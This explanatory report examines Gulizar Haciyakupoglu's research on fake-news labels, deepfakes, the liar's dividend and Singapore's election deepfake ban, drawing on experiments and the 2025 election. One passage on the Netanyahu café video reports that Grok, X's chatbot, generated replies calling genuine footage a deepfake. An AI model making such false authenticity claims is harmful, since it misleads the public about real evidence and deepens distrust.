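# Gulizar Haciyakupoglu on deepfakes, elections and public trust

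## Who Haciyakupoglu is and what she has written about deepfakes

Gulizar Haciyakupoglu is a communications researcher in Singapore. She studies online harms and influence operations, which are organised and often covert efforts to sway what a population believes or does. Deepfakes are images and recordings, made with artificial intelligence (AI), that imitate a real person. A forger can use them in an influence operation, by faking a candidate's statement before a vote, or to harm someone online, by putting a schoolgirl's face on a naked body. Most of Haciyakupoglu's published work, though, deals with older problems, such as politicians' use of the label "fake news", foreign meddling in politics and the abuse of women online.

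### Her post and research fields

According to her staff profile, Haciyakupoglu works as a research fellow at CENS, the Centre of Excellence for National Security. CENS is part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. According to RSIS's *A Review of 2025*, the school began in 1996 as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, added CENS in 2006 and was renamed in 2007 after Singapore's first foreign minister. CENS studies cybersecurity, disinformation, foreign interference, radicalisation and how new technology affects them, with particular attention to small states and non-Western regions.

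RSIS last updated the profile in 2023, so it may be out of date. The most recent evidence of her work at the centre is RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026), the report of a disinformation conference that CENS held in October 2025. She edited it with a CENS colleague, Dymples Leong, and RSIS published it in July 2026, naming the editors without their job titles. She was therefore still working with CENS at some point after the conference, most likely in the same post, though her current title is unconfirmed.

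Haciyakupoglu took a bachelor's degree in global and international affairs, run jointly by Binghamton and Boğaziçi universities, then a master's in political communication at Sheffield and a doctorate in communications and new media at the National University of Singapore. Before her academic career, she was a channel sales manager at IBM Turkey, according to her biography at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Her profile lists disinformation campaigns, trust in cyberspace, online activism and gender equality advocacy among her fields. Her interest in trust dates back to at least 2015, when she published a journal article on social media and trust during Turkey's Gezi protests, the mass demonstrations of 2013.

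### The terms

In *Singapore Battles Against Deepfakes, Consent, and Digital Harms in the AI Age*, an op-ed for The Diplomat, Haciyakupoglu and Rao (2024) define deepfakes as "digitally altered content (image, video, or audio)" that uses AI to imitate someone's appearance or voice. They clearly also mean to include videos that software generates from scratch, which "altered" would exclude if read strictly. A definition closer to their usage is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to imitate a person's appearance or voice.

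Synthetic media is a broader category than deepfakes. It includes any image, video, audio or text that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A news story written by a chatbot is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because it doesn't imitate anyone's face or voice. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, also classes deepfakes as synthetic media in *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility* (2026).

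Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is false information that they spread in order to deceive. Someone who forges a candidate's speech and releases it to deceive people is spreading disinformation, but an uncle who believes the speech and forwards it to the family chat is spreading misinformation. Writers in this field do not always distinguish between the two. Haciyakupoglu and Rao, for example, refer to "disinformation, including election-related misinformation", as if misinformation were a kind of disinformation.

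The last term, "liar's dividend", was coined by Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A minister recorded taking a bribe can say that the recording is a deepfake, and the excuse becomes more believable as the public learns how good fakes can be. Haciyakupoglu and Rao do not use the term, and the closest thing in Haciyakupoglu's work is her 2018 study of the "fake news" label in Malaysia.

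### How generative AI made deepfakes cheap

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a large store of examples and then produces new images, sound or text. It removes much of the labour from forgery. Someone who wanted a false nude of a celebrity once had to edit it by hand in a program such as Photoshop, which took skill and time. Chia (2024) reported in the Straits Times article *Easy access to deepfake porn services raises alarm* that users of newer services upload one picture of a face, which the software joins to a digitally rendered body within seconds, often for free. The developer has already trained the model, so the user needs only a small sample of the victim's likeness.

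Haciyakupoglu and Rao conclude that the tools are now within reach of ordinary internet users as well as cybercriminals and terrorists. They add that the amount of image and audio a forger needs was already falling in 2024. Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the 2025 CENS conference that fake audio takes less training data and computing power than other kinds of fakes, and that it has been more useful to propagandists.

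But Watts also said that AI remains hard to use convincingly, because people identify the fakes quickly, and that much of the output is of doubtful quality. A year earlier, Samantha Bradshaw of American University told the same conference that propagandists could make high-quality disinformation long before generative AI, so it is debatable whether the technology has changed the problem or only sped it up (Tan, Prada and colleagues, 2025, *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024*). The evidence here firmly establishes that AI has reduced the cost and skill needed to make fakes, but not that the fakes have become correspondingly more persuasive.

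### Her relevant writing, 2018 to 2026

The list below draws on her profile and on the CENS publication list, *Disinformation and Online Harms*. It leaves out work on unrelated subjects, such as foreign investment screening. The profile does not list co-authors for policy reports, so any of them may have been co-written.

- March 2018: *Countering Fake News: A Survey of Recent Global Initiatives*, a policy report with Jennifer Yang Hui, Dymples Leong and Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman. The subject is countermeasures against false news, not AI.
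- April and autumn 2018: an op-ed on Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act and the journal article "The 'Fake News' Label and Politicisation of Malaysia's Elections", both her own. They concern a law and a label; neither is about AI.
- January and February 2019: a book chapter with Benjamin Ang on China's information operations in the Taiwan Straits, and a chapter and an op-ed of her own on disinformation. AI is not the main subject of any of them.
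- March 2020: a report on a workshop about online falsehoods, with Muhammad Faizal. One panel discussed deepfakes.
- March and April 2020: *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* and *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference*, two policy reports about the conduct of states rather than about AI.
- December 2021 to November 2022: a policy report on gender and security in digital space, followed by an op-ed on gendered cyber abuse and an edited book, the last two with Yasmine Wong. The subject is harassment and disinformation by any means.
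- June 2024: "Information Pollution and the War in Gaza: Implications for Singapore", a commentary with Yasmine Wong. It deals with wartime falsehoods in general.
- December 2024: the op-ed with Anuradha Rao, which is about deepfakes throughout.
- March 2025: the report on the 2024 CENS conference, which she edited with Dymples Leong and helped to write up. Several speakers dealt with generative AI.
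- April 2025: *Socioeconomic, Informational, and Attitudinal Predictors of Misinformation Belief* (2025), a policy report with D.J. Flynn and Nina Wiesehomeier. The executive summary makes no mention of AI.
- July 2026: the report on the 2025 CENS conference, again as editor with Leong. AI runs through much of it, in the speakers' words.

The April 2025 report is the most substantial recent work, though it bears on deepfakes only indirectly. Haciyakupoglu, Flynn and Wiesehomeier ran surveys in Spain, Portugal, the United States and India that featured 30 false stories, and looked for traits associated with believing them. In all four countries, people who relied more on social media were more likely to believe the stories. The groups with the strongest link varied by country, and in the United States it was strongest among people with a high interest in politics. This is a correlation, so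 social media may make people more credulous, or credulous people may favour social media. The US finding counts against the idea that political engagement protects voters from believing false stories.

She has published little more in 2026. RSIS's list of what its staff publish elsewhere has no entry under her name up to early July, and RSIS itself published no commentary by her between mid-April and 9 July.

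Haciyakupoglu's only work directly about deepfakes is an op-ed of roughly 1,500 words, written with Rao. (RSIS lists Haciyakupoglu first, while The Diplomat lists Rao first.) The op-ed is mainly about sexual images. The writers give elections two sentences, noting that deepfake disinformation appeared in recent Indian, Indonesian and American campaigns and that Singapore responded with a ban on deepfakes of candidates. They do not discuss public trust. Her view of how deepfakes affect elections and trust can therefore only be inferred from her work on other kinds of falsehood.

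### Deepfake arguments by speakers and colleagues

Readers of conference reports could easily credit her with more than this. The first report, from March 2020, covers a workshop that CENS held in Singapore on 4 and 5 November 2019 with nineteen speakers. In the executive summary on the RSIS website, Haciyakupoglu and Muhammad Faizal wrote that a panel on tactics and technology had considered the advance of deepfakes and asked how much they matter compared with other ways of manipulating information. The summary does not attribute the question to a speaker or answer it. It shows that people at the workshop, three years before ChatGPT, doubted the importance of deepfakes enough to debate it, but not which side she took.

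Speakers at the later conferences gave differing answers. In November 2024 Graham Brookie of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American group that investigates disinformation, called AI in that year's elections "pervasive, but not persuasive". He knew of no case in which generative AI had definitively swung a result, although he thought it was deepening a general loss of trust. Doowan Lee of the company EdgeTheory was more alarmed. He cited a deepfake in Bangladesh, made to look like an international news report, that attacked the country's policy on Gaza a day or two before the January 2024 election and had drawn millions of views by the time polls opened. Both men can be right, because a deepfake can reach millions of people without changing an election's result.

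The argument continued in October 2025. Sahana Udupa, a media anthropologist in Munich, said that the networks that spread extreme speech matter more than the sophistication of the AI behind it, and called the impact of deepfakes on elections questionable. Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore cited survey data from the run-up to Singapore's 2025 general election, in which one in three respondents said they regularly came across AI-manipulated content. Soon suggested three possible reasons why the share was not higher: campaigners held back, the new law deterred them, or some fakes were too realistic for voters to notice. The third possibility is a problem for any survey of this kind, since respondents can report only the fakes they recognised.

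Haciyakupoglu edited the accounts of both conferences and was also one of eleven rapporteurs for the 2024 conference. She is therefore a good guide to what the speakers said, but these roles are not evidence that she agrees with Brookie or Lee.

Her colleagues' writing is a second source of confusion. *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (Ang and Faizal 2024), a commentary of 23 July 2024, is the RSIS text that comes closest to a general argument about deepfakes and the state. Haciyakupoglu had no part in it, though she has written with each of them. Benjamin Ang heads CENS, and Muhammad Faizal works in another part of RSIS. They focus on military threats and argue that deepfakes are most dangerous in combination with cyberattacks. They point to the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when attackers broke into a Ukrainian news website to post a fake video of President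 Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. They also cite a fake recording from 2024 in which President Marcos of the Philippines seemed to order his forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea. They recommend closer cyber defence cooperation among Southeast Asian states.

Other CENS researchers had written about the subject earlier. Jennifer Yang Hui wrote about deepfakes in Indonesia in 2020, Dymples Leong contributed a book chapter in 2022, and Asha Hemrajani examined China's deepfake rules in March 2023, more than a year and a half before Haciyakupoglu and Rao published their op-ed.

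## How calling true reports fake weakens trust

Two years before the earliest of those deepfake papers, Haciyakupoglu studied how politicians can make people doubt a true report simply by calling it fake. Her case was Malaysia's general election of May 2018. The politicians she wrote about did not need AI, and most of what they dismissed was ordinary journalism.

### The "fake news" label in Malaysia

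The Malaysian election set Prime Minister Najib Razak against Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister who had once led Najib's coalition, Barisan Nasional. The coalition had governed since independence. Najib also faced claims that money missing from 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund, had gone into his personal account. In *The 'Fake News' Label and Politicisation of Malaysia's Elections*, Haciyakupoglu (2018) traced how his government responded to these claims.

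In March 2018 Jailani Johari, the deputy communications minister, told the foreign press to stop circulating "fake news" about the 1MDB fund and said that any information on it that the government had not verified would be "deemed as fake news". By that standard, a report accusing the prime minister could count as true only if his own government confirmed it. In a speech launching a website meant to give voters accurate information, Najib also accused the opposition of pushing fake news about 1MDB. His coalition applied the label to the news site Malaysiakini, the London-based Sarawak Report and international news agencies.

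The government also blocked the publishing site Medium and the magazine Asia Sentinel for carrying a Sarawak Report article on the graft allegations, and The Malaysian Insider over an "unverified" report about the corruption probe. The opposition used "fake news" to mean government propaganda. Some false stories also worked against the government, including a viral one about Bangladeshis in blue caps arriving to vote illegally.

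Haciyakupoglu argues that all this promoted "particular truths at the expense of others" and interrupted the exchange of information that a democratic election needs. She does not claim that it won votes, and she says she did not measure its effect on voters. She relied on English-language news coverage and academic literature because she had no time to get ethics approval for interviews or surveys. She thinks the "fake" label may have hurt Najib with some voters. He lost, and after the election the regulator lifted its bans on Medium and the Sarawak Report. By then, she wrote, investigators' findings suggested that some of the accusations dismissed as fake might have been accurate. Malaysian courts later convicted Najib of corruption in the affair.

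### The Anti-Fake News Act

Najib's government also put the term "fake news" into criminal law. Parliament adopted the Anti-Fake News Act on 3 April 2018, and it took effect after publication on 11 April, according to ARTICLE 19 (2018), a group that campaigns for free expression. World Politics Review's *Southeast Asia's Troubling New Fight Against 'Fake News'* (2018) reported that anyone who "maliciously" created or spread fake news faced up to six years in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit, then about $128,000. The Act defined fake news as anything "wholly or partly false", including visuals and audio recordings. A deepfake would have met that definition, but so would a careful newspaper report with one wrong figure, so the reporter's protection would have depended on the word "maliciously".

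*Malaysia's Elections and the Anti-Fake News Act* (Haciyakupoglu, 2018), an op-ed published in The Diplomat two weeks before the vote, began with one of the Act's illustrations, in which someone tells a press conference that a supermarket owner will give gifts to customers, knowing that the owner has no such plan. Days after the law passed, a viral message made a similar claim, that the Crown Prince of Johor would pay for people's groceries at a supermarket, and hundreds of people went.

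In the journal article, Haciyakupoglu uses the same incident as evidence that the Act failed to stop falsehoods. The Act also did not silence the opposition. In the last days of the campaign, the authorities investigated Mahathir for saying that someone had sabotaged his plane, and the opposition politician Rafizi Ramli for comments about the filing of nomination papers. Both cases were unresolved when she wrote, and the only person she records being sentenced was a Danish citizen. Mahathir's side promised during the campaign to repeal the Act.

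Repeal took longer than the new government expected. The lower house passed the repeal bill in August 2018, but the Senate rejected it in September, preferring to amend the law, according to *Malaysia's Anti Fake News Act 2018* (2019), from the Malaysian think tank ISIS Malaysia. Barisan Nasional still dominated the Senate, but the constitution let the Senate delay a bill for no more than a year, according to ISIS Malaysia's *No Silver Bullet for Fake News in a New Malaysia* (2019). *Beyond Legal Measures*, a later study of Malaysian responses to misinformation, dates the repeal to 2020. The conclusion of Haciyakupoglu's article calls the Act "already abolished", but a footnote correctly records that Barisan Nasional had stalled the repeal.

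### How the liar's dividend works

The liar's dividend is the gain from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor caught on tape making derogatory remarks about women and Black people. Fouts called the recordings "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. People know that recordings can be faked, especially since AI made it easy, and few can examine one for themselves. Even if no one is convinced that the tapes are fake, doubt is enough to stop some people from turning against the mayor, so he keeps support that he would otherwise have lost.

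Schiff and colleagues distinguish two ways of making the excuse. In the first, informational uncertainty, a politician says that nobody knows what to believe any more. In the second, oppositional rallying, a politician blames enemies for inventing the story, which gives supporters a reason to stay loyal.

Haciyakupoglu's account of Malaysia matches much of this. When damaging reports about Najib appeared, he and his ministers called them fake, and the public was in a poor position to judge. She cites a survey in which 63% of Malaysians could not tell good journalism from rumour. Najib's attacks on the opposition also look like oppositional rallying. But his government could block a website or prosecute its critics, so it could suppress a report even if readers believed it, while a mayor embarrassed by a tape can rely only on the public's doubt. The Malaysian reports were also written journalism,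 so believing them depended on trusting the reporter. A politician who calls a recording a deepfake is asking people to distrust something they can see or hear.

She also leaves open whether the label helped the people who used it, so she does not show that there was a dividend. Her concern is the damage to public information. The article uses neither the term "liar's dividend" nor "deepfake". The first term was very new (a Guardian column used it in a headline in July 2018, a few months before her article came out), so its absence means little.

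### Experiments on false claims of fakery

Schiff and colleagues tested whether falsely calling a true report fake helps a politician. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, four of which compared a false claim of misinformation with silence. Each participant read a transcript or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive. The participant then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement calling the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement said that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there", as the researchers put it in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), a commentary for the Brookings Institution. The other blamed political opponents.

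Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each claim raised that support compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Experiment | Form of the scandal | "Nobody can know what's true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
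|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 (2,503 people) | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| November 2022 (4,432 people) | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No significant effect | +0.14 |

False denials clearly helped politicians when the scandal was reported in writing. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript and got no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. When the scandal was shown on video, false denials failed in three cases out of four. The exception may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the later experiment also took place just after the 2022 midterm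 elections, when party feeling was high, and recruited participants from a different survey platform.

These results are directly relevant to Malaysia, because Najib's government was dismissing written reports. They also suggest that the label's effect depends less on AI than the theory implies. In a further experiment with 2,996 people, again using written scandals, a claim of misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations but did not significantly beat a plain "I didn't say it", which politicians have always been able to say.

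Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was as safe from false claims of fakery as the American results implied. They noted that participants in the American research had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and that people tend to believe what they have encountered before. In early 2024, they recruited 182 people through German-language social media and a survey-sharing site and showed them a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

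The two politicians were rated as much better leaders when they falsely claimed the video was a deepfake than when they apologized. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one scored 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, though for one of the politicians the average answer only reached "undecided".

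This is good evidence that a deepfake claim can make people doubt a real video. It is weaker evidence that the claim helps the politician, because it was compared with an apology, which admits the drinking. Some of the gap must come from the confession, and without a group that saw no response there is no way to tell how much. This fits the researchers' own analysis, in which suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points). So their result doesn't contradict the American finding that a deepfake claim usually does no better than silence. The participants, most of them students, also couldn't vote for or against these politicians and had no party loyalty at stake.

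### Doubt without a liar: the Netanyahu videos

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread online that an Iranian strike had killed or injured Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He gave a televised press conference on 12 March. An X user posted a screenshot in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, a well-known flaw of AI-generated images, and asked whether he was still alive. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (2026). Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, checked the full recording and found five fingers and a shadow on his palm.

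Netanyahu answered on 15 March with a video from a café, in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands, but the doubts continued. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* (2026) reported that Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated replies calling the video a deepfake. Other doubters said that his coffee should have spilled, and that his ring vanished partway through another video he posted the next day. PolitiFact (2026), an American fact-checking organisation, compared the café's interior with older footage and found that it matched. The café had also posted pictures of the visit.

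The case has most of the features of the liar's dividend, including real footage, a public that knows about deepfakes, and doubt that outlasts the evidence, but no liar benefited from it. The videos didn't show Netanyahu doing anything wrong, and he wanted people to believe them, so the doubt worked against him when strangers called them fake. Schiff and colleagues recount a similar, earlier case in Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

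Netanyahu's case shows that a leader who tells the truth can struggle to prove it, even with new footage and outside confirmation. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told Arab News, "When everything could be fake, it becomes easy to believe that anything is." However, five million views and a stream of sceptical replies do not show how many people thought Netanyahu was dead.

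### Whom people trust instead

Rubinson's remark implies that false alarms about fakes weaken trust in general. So far, the experiments provide little evidence for this. Schiff and colleagues expected claims of misinformation to lower trust in the media but found no such effect when they compared the claims with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. Grohmann and colleagues found no difference in trust between their two groups. Participants who were more suspicious of the video trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and distrustful people may be quicker to suspect a video.

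All of these participants saw one or two claims in a single sitting, so Haciyakupoglu's worry about repeated use is still untested. Malaysians, by contrast, heard the label from their own government for months, and according to the figures she cites, only 30% of them trusted the news overall.

She also considers where people turn when they distrust the news. Only 21% of Malaysians trusted social media, yet 54% got news through WhatsApp, where much of it comes from people they know. She suggests that they may accept a falsehood without much scrutiny when a friend or relative passes it on, and that members of large group chats then spread it to other groups. She presents this as likely, drawing on other people's research into how we judge what we read online. Her example is the message about free groceries in Johor, which spread on WhatsApp. Her 2015 article on the Gezi protests was also about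 trust on social media.

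## How false content divides the public and misleads voters

Haciyakupoglu's study of Malaysia was mostly about true reports that politicians called false. Six years later, she and Yasmine Wong, a colleague at CENS, wrote about false content that people believe. In their commentary *Information Pollution and the War in Gaza*, Wong and Haciyakupoglu (2024) argue that falsehoods about a distant war can set Singaporeans against one another.

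### Falsehoods about the war in Gaza

They describe four types of false content, all familiar from before the war:

- Decontextualised content is real material in a false context. People shared a 2015 video from Guatemala as footage of an attack on an Israeli woman in Gaza.
- A false connection joins genuine material to a false or unrelated caption, title or picture. Videos of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un that had nothing to do with the war circulated with English captions about it.
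- Imposter content comes from a source that imitates a real person or organisation. Some of those spreading falsehoods about the war imitated the BBC and the Jerusalem Post.
- Manipulated content is real material that someone has altered. A forger changed a July 2023 memo on aid to Ukraine so that it promised Israel US$8 billion in American military aid.

The commentary lists the types and then the examples in the same order, without pairing them. None of these examples needed AI, and for the Guatemalan video a false description was enough. The commentary covers AI-generated footage in one short sentence, about videos that people passed off as the aftermath of Iran's missile attack on Israel in April 2024. Some were AI-generated, while others came from earlier conflicts and video games.

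The commentary's central claim is that disinformation and social divisions reinforce each other. People who already feel that the world is treating their fellow believers unjustly are more likely to accept a false story that fits this grievance. The story then deepens the grievance and makes them more receptive to the next one. This is plausible, but Wong and Haciyakupoglu don't measure it. They point to a worldwide surge in Islamophobic and antisemitic incidents, which the war could have caused even without false stories.

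Their main local example is a Facebook post by the Israeli embassy in Singapore. On 24 March 2024 the embassy wrote that "Israel" appears 43 times in the Quran and "Palestine" not once. The government told the embassy to take the post down immediately, and the embassy said it had gone up without approval. K. Shanmugam, a government minister, called it an "astonishing attempt to rewrite history" and objected to the use of religious texts to make a political point. Checking the word counts could not have settled that objection. The post was divisive because of its message, and its source was clear.

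This helps explain why Wong and Haciyakupoglu recommend more than teaching people to spot fakes. They think Singapore's existing media literacy programmes, such as the National Library Board's SURE ("source, understand, research, evaluate"), offer some protection. But emotional stories can still catch people off guard, and in wartime even official sources may be unreliable. They therefore also want safe spaces where people can discuss the war openly and civilly. They concede that this is hard to balance with the state's management of information, which they believe has kept disputes over Gaza from escalating.

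### Foreign interference

The embassy was trying to influence opinion in Singapore, but it did so under its own name. Haciyakupoglu and five RSIS colleagues, including Benjamin Ang and Muhammad Faizal, had distinguished open from covert influence in two reports four years earlier. In *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia*, which RSIS published in March 2020, they place the conduct of foreign entities on a spectrum from open, legitimate influence to deceptive, illegitimate interference. Their cases come from Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Australia, and include covert funding of politicians and media, cyberattacks and hostile information campaigns. They conclude that each state should clearly define what foreigners must not do in its politics.

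The second report, *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference*, came out at RSIS that April. It repeats the group's definition, under which a foreign entity interferes when, with hostile intent, it acts deliberately, covertly and deceptively to disrupt another state's politics and policies. The entity need not be a government. The report then proposes a response in five steps:

1. Understand the adversary's objectives.
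2. Assess the defending state's own vulnerabilities.
3. Set clear goals for the countermeasures.
4. Set up a task force to direct the strategic response.
5. Counter specific tactics where necessary.

At the second step, the report warns governments to watch for attacks on several fronts but not to mistake a foreign entity's legitimate activity for interference. The warning matters because an accusation of interference can discredit an argument just for coming from a foreigner. The embassy's post probably doesn't count as interference under this definition, since nothing about it was covert.

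Neither report's summary mentions deepfakes. In this framework, a deepfake would be one possible tool in a hostile information campaign. The defending state would consider the adversary's aims and its own weak points before dealing with the video.

### What the election deepfake ban covers

In an op-ed in The Diplomat, Haciyakupoglu and Anuradha Rao say that deepfakes in the Indian, Indonesian and US elections prompted Singapore's ban, which Parliament passed in October 2024. They don't describe any of these deepfakes or say that any changed an election result.

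The government's account supports the claim about motive. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, took the law through Parliament. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024) cited a threefold rise in deepfake incidents in India over a year and a more than 15-fold rise in Indonesia. The figures, from the technology company Sumsub, cover all deepfake incidents and don't show how many concerned elections. She also described robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

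The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish digitally generated or manipulated online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The offence applies only if the content is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

These conditions cover more than the word "deepfake" suggests. Online election advertising includes any internet material that someone could reasonably regard as promoting or harming a candidate or party, so an ordinary user's post can count. *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), from Teo's ministry, MDDI, lists Photoshop, dubbing and splicing as examples of editing without AI that also counts. In one of the Bill's illustrations, a candidate really said two sentences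 in a video, but an editor added a long pause between them. Fakes that flatter a candidate are illegal too. Labelling a video as AI-generated doesn't make it legal, because viewers may miss the label and others can remove it before resharing the video.

The ban runs from the writ that starts an election until the polls close. Before nomination day, it protects only people who have paid the election deposit and agreed to let the authorities publish their names. The Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, can order users, social media companies and internet providers to take down the content or block it in Singapore. The officer relies mainly on the candidate's declaration that the content is false and on a technical check. The officer can act without a declaration only in exceptional cases.

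Anyone who publishes a banned fake faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. A social media company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration, perhaps to remove an embarrassing but genuine video, can be fined up to S$2,000 and lose the seat. This last penalty directly addresses the liar's dividend, which one MP raised in the debate.

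### Gaps in the ban

Several of the foreign deepfakes that worried Singapore would have fallen outside its ban, which covers online material depicting candidates. Soon (2024), in *Safeguarding Elections from the Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an Indonesian deepfake of Suharto, the country's late dictator. Teo (2025), in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*, recalls doctored videos in which Bollywood stars seemed to criticise India's government. Neither Suharto nor the stars were candidates. The deepfake of Biden reached voters by telephone, which the Singapore law does not cover.

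MPs asked why the ban did not protect influencers and artistes. Teo (2024), in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, replied that nobody could say how influential a person would have to be to be covered, and that people who are misrepresented should speak up themselves. The drafting point is fair, but the ban still lets a forger fake an influencer's endorsement of a candidate, even though faking the candidate would be a crime.

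Private messages are also exempt. He Ting Ru, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, worried in *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (He, 2024) that this exemption would let disinformation through. She pointed out that a fake recording of a Slovak politician had spread on Telegram channels before the country's 2023 election. Teo answered that large groups that strangers can freely join do not count as private. Family chats and small groups of friends remain exempt, although Haciyakupoglu's work on Malaysia suggests that people may accept falsehoods there with the least scrutiny.

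The third gap is the period before the ban starts. Deepfakes can circulate for months before an election, and He asked what would happen to those. Teo said the ban could not start a fixed number of days before polling because nobody knows the date until the writ is issued. She promised a code of practice that would require social media companies to deal with manipulated content all year round.

Until an election begins, the government's main tool against such falsehoods is the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA). The two laws differ in who decides and what usually happens to the content.

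| | Election deepfake ban | POFMA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Realistic fakes of candidates in online election material | False statements of fact, when action is in the public interest |
| Period | From the writ to the close of polling | At any time |
| Who gives the order | The Returning Officer | A minister, or an appointed substitute during elections |
| Usual order | Remove or block the content | Publish a correction beside it, though removal is possible |
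| Top fine for a platform that disobeys | S$1 million | S$1 million |

Teo argued that a separate law was needed because a correction leaves the falsehood online and never reaches everyone who saw it. A campaign of about nine days leaves little time for the truth to reach voters.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the ban fear that officials will use it against dissent. CybersecAsia, a trade news site, reported that free-speech advocates had warned that people might hold back legitimate criticism of candidates in case it was taken for manipulation. POFMA's record gives the critics some reason to worry. *Singapore's fake news law trips up opposition as election looms* (2020), a Reuters report in The Star, described orders to put warnings on opposition figures' comments days before the 2020 vote, and noted that the authorities had repeatedly used the law against such figures.

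The government replied that the ban is narrow and applies equally to every party. It doesn't cover memes, cartoons and satire that nobody would take for real footage. Teo said the government had considered banning all political deepfakes during elections and decided against it, so the law isn't the "blanket" ban that Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, called it. The Returning Officer doesn't consider whether a fake helps or hurts a candidate. Anyone who objects to an order can appeal to the officer and then ask a court to review the decision.

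These are real limits, and every MP who voted, including those in the opposition, supported the Bill. A critic can still call a candidate corrupt or incompetent without breaking this law, as long as they don't use a realistic fake. The reply is weaker on enforcement. The Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and an opposition politician quoted by The Online Citizen (2024) argued that elections could never be fair under that arrangement. A court could overrule a biased order, but perhaps only after people had voted.

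### The election of May 2025

Singapore first applied the ban in the general election of 3 May 2025, for which the election period started on 15 April (Singapore Law Watch, 2025). Fakes had appeared before then. *Will deepfakes impact Singapore's GE2025 election?* (Siew, 2025) described one clip of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's late founding prime minister, climbing out of his grave, and another of the opposition leader Chee Soon Juan squaring up to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. Halimah Yacob, a former president, went to the police over a deepfake in which she seemed to criticise the government. In a public statement that the South China Morning Post quoted, she called it "scary how AI is being used to influence voters". The ban did not cover her case because the election had not begun and she wasn't a candidate.

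The best-known figure for the campaign, 73 AI-generated videos about the election and Wong, comes from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. It reached readers abroad through a wire story from the Indian news agency PTI, which ran in The Week, for example, as *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The OECD's *Surge in AI-generated Political Videos Ahead of Singapore Elections* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, relies on press coverage of the same count, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

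CNA thought that 11 of the videos might break the new law, or 27 on a wider count. The most widely circulated of the 11, with more than 70,000 plays on TikTok, showed an AI-generated portrait of Wong with a Thai voiceover. Its caption correctly said that Parliament had been dissolved. It is hard to see how this could have misled many Singaporean voters, and readers who saw the word "surge" in the headlines would have had little idea how mild some of the material was.

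There is no public sign that the Returning Officer used the ban. The Elections Department's list of 2025 press releases (ELD, 2025) includes one takedown notice and nothing about a deepfake. Teo had promised that the public would hear about orders against banned fakes, so the lack of an announcement there is fairly good evidence that there were no such orders, though a notice could have appeared elsewhere.

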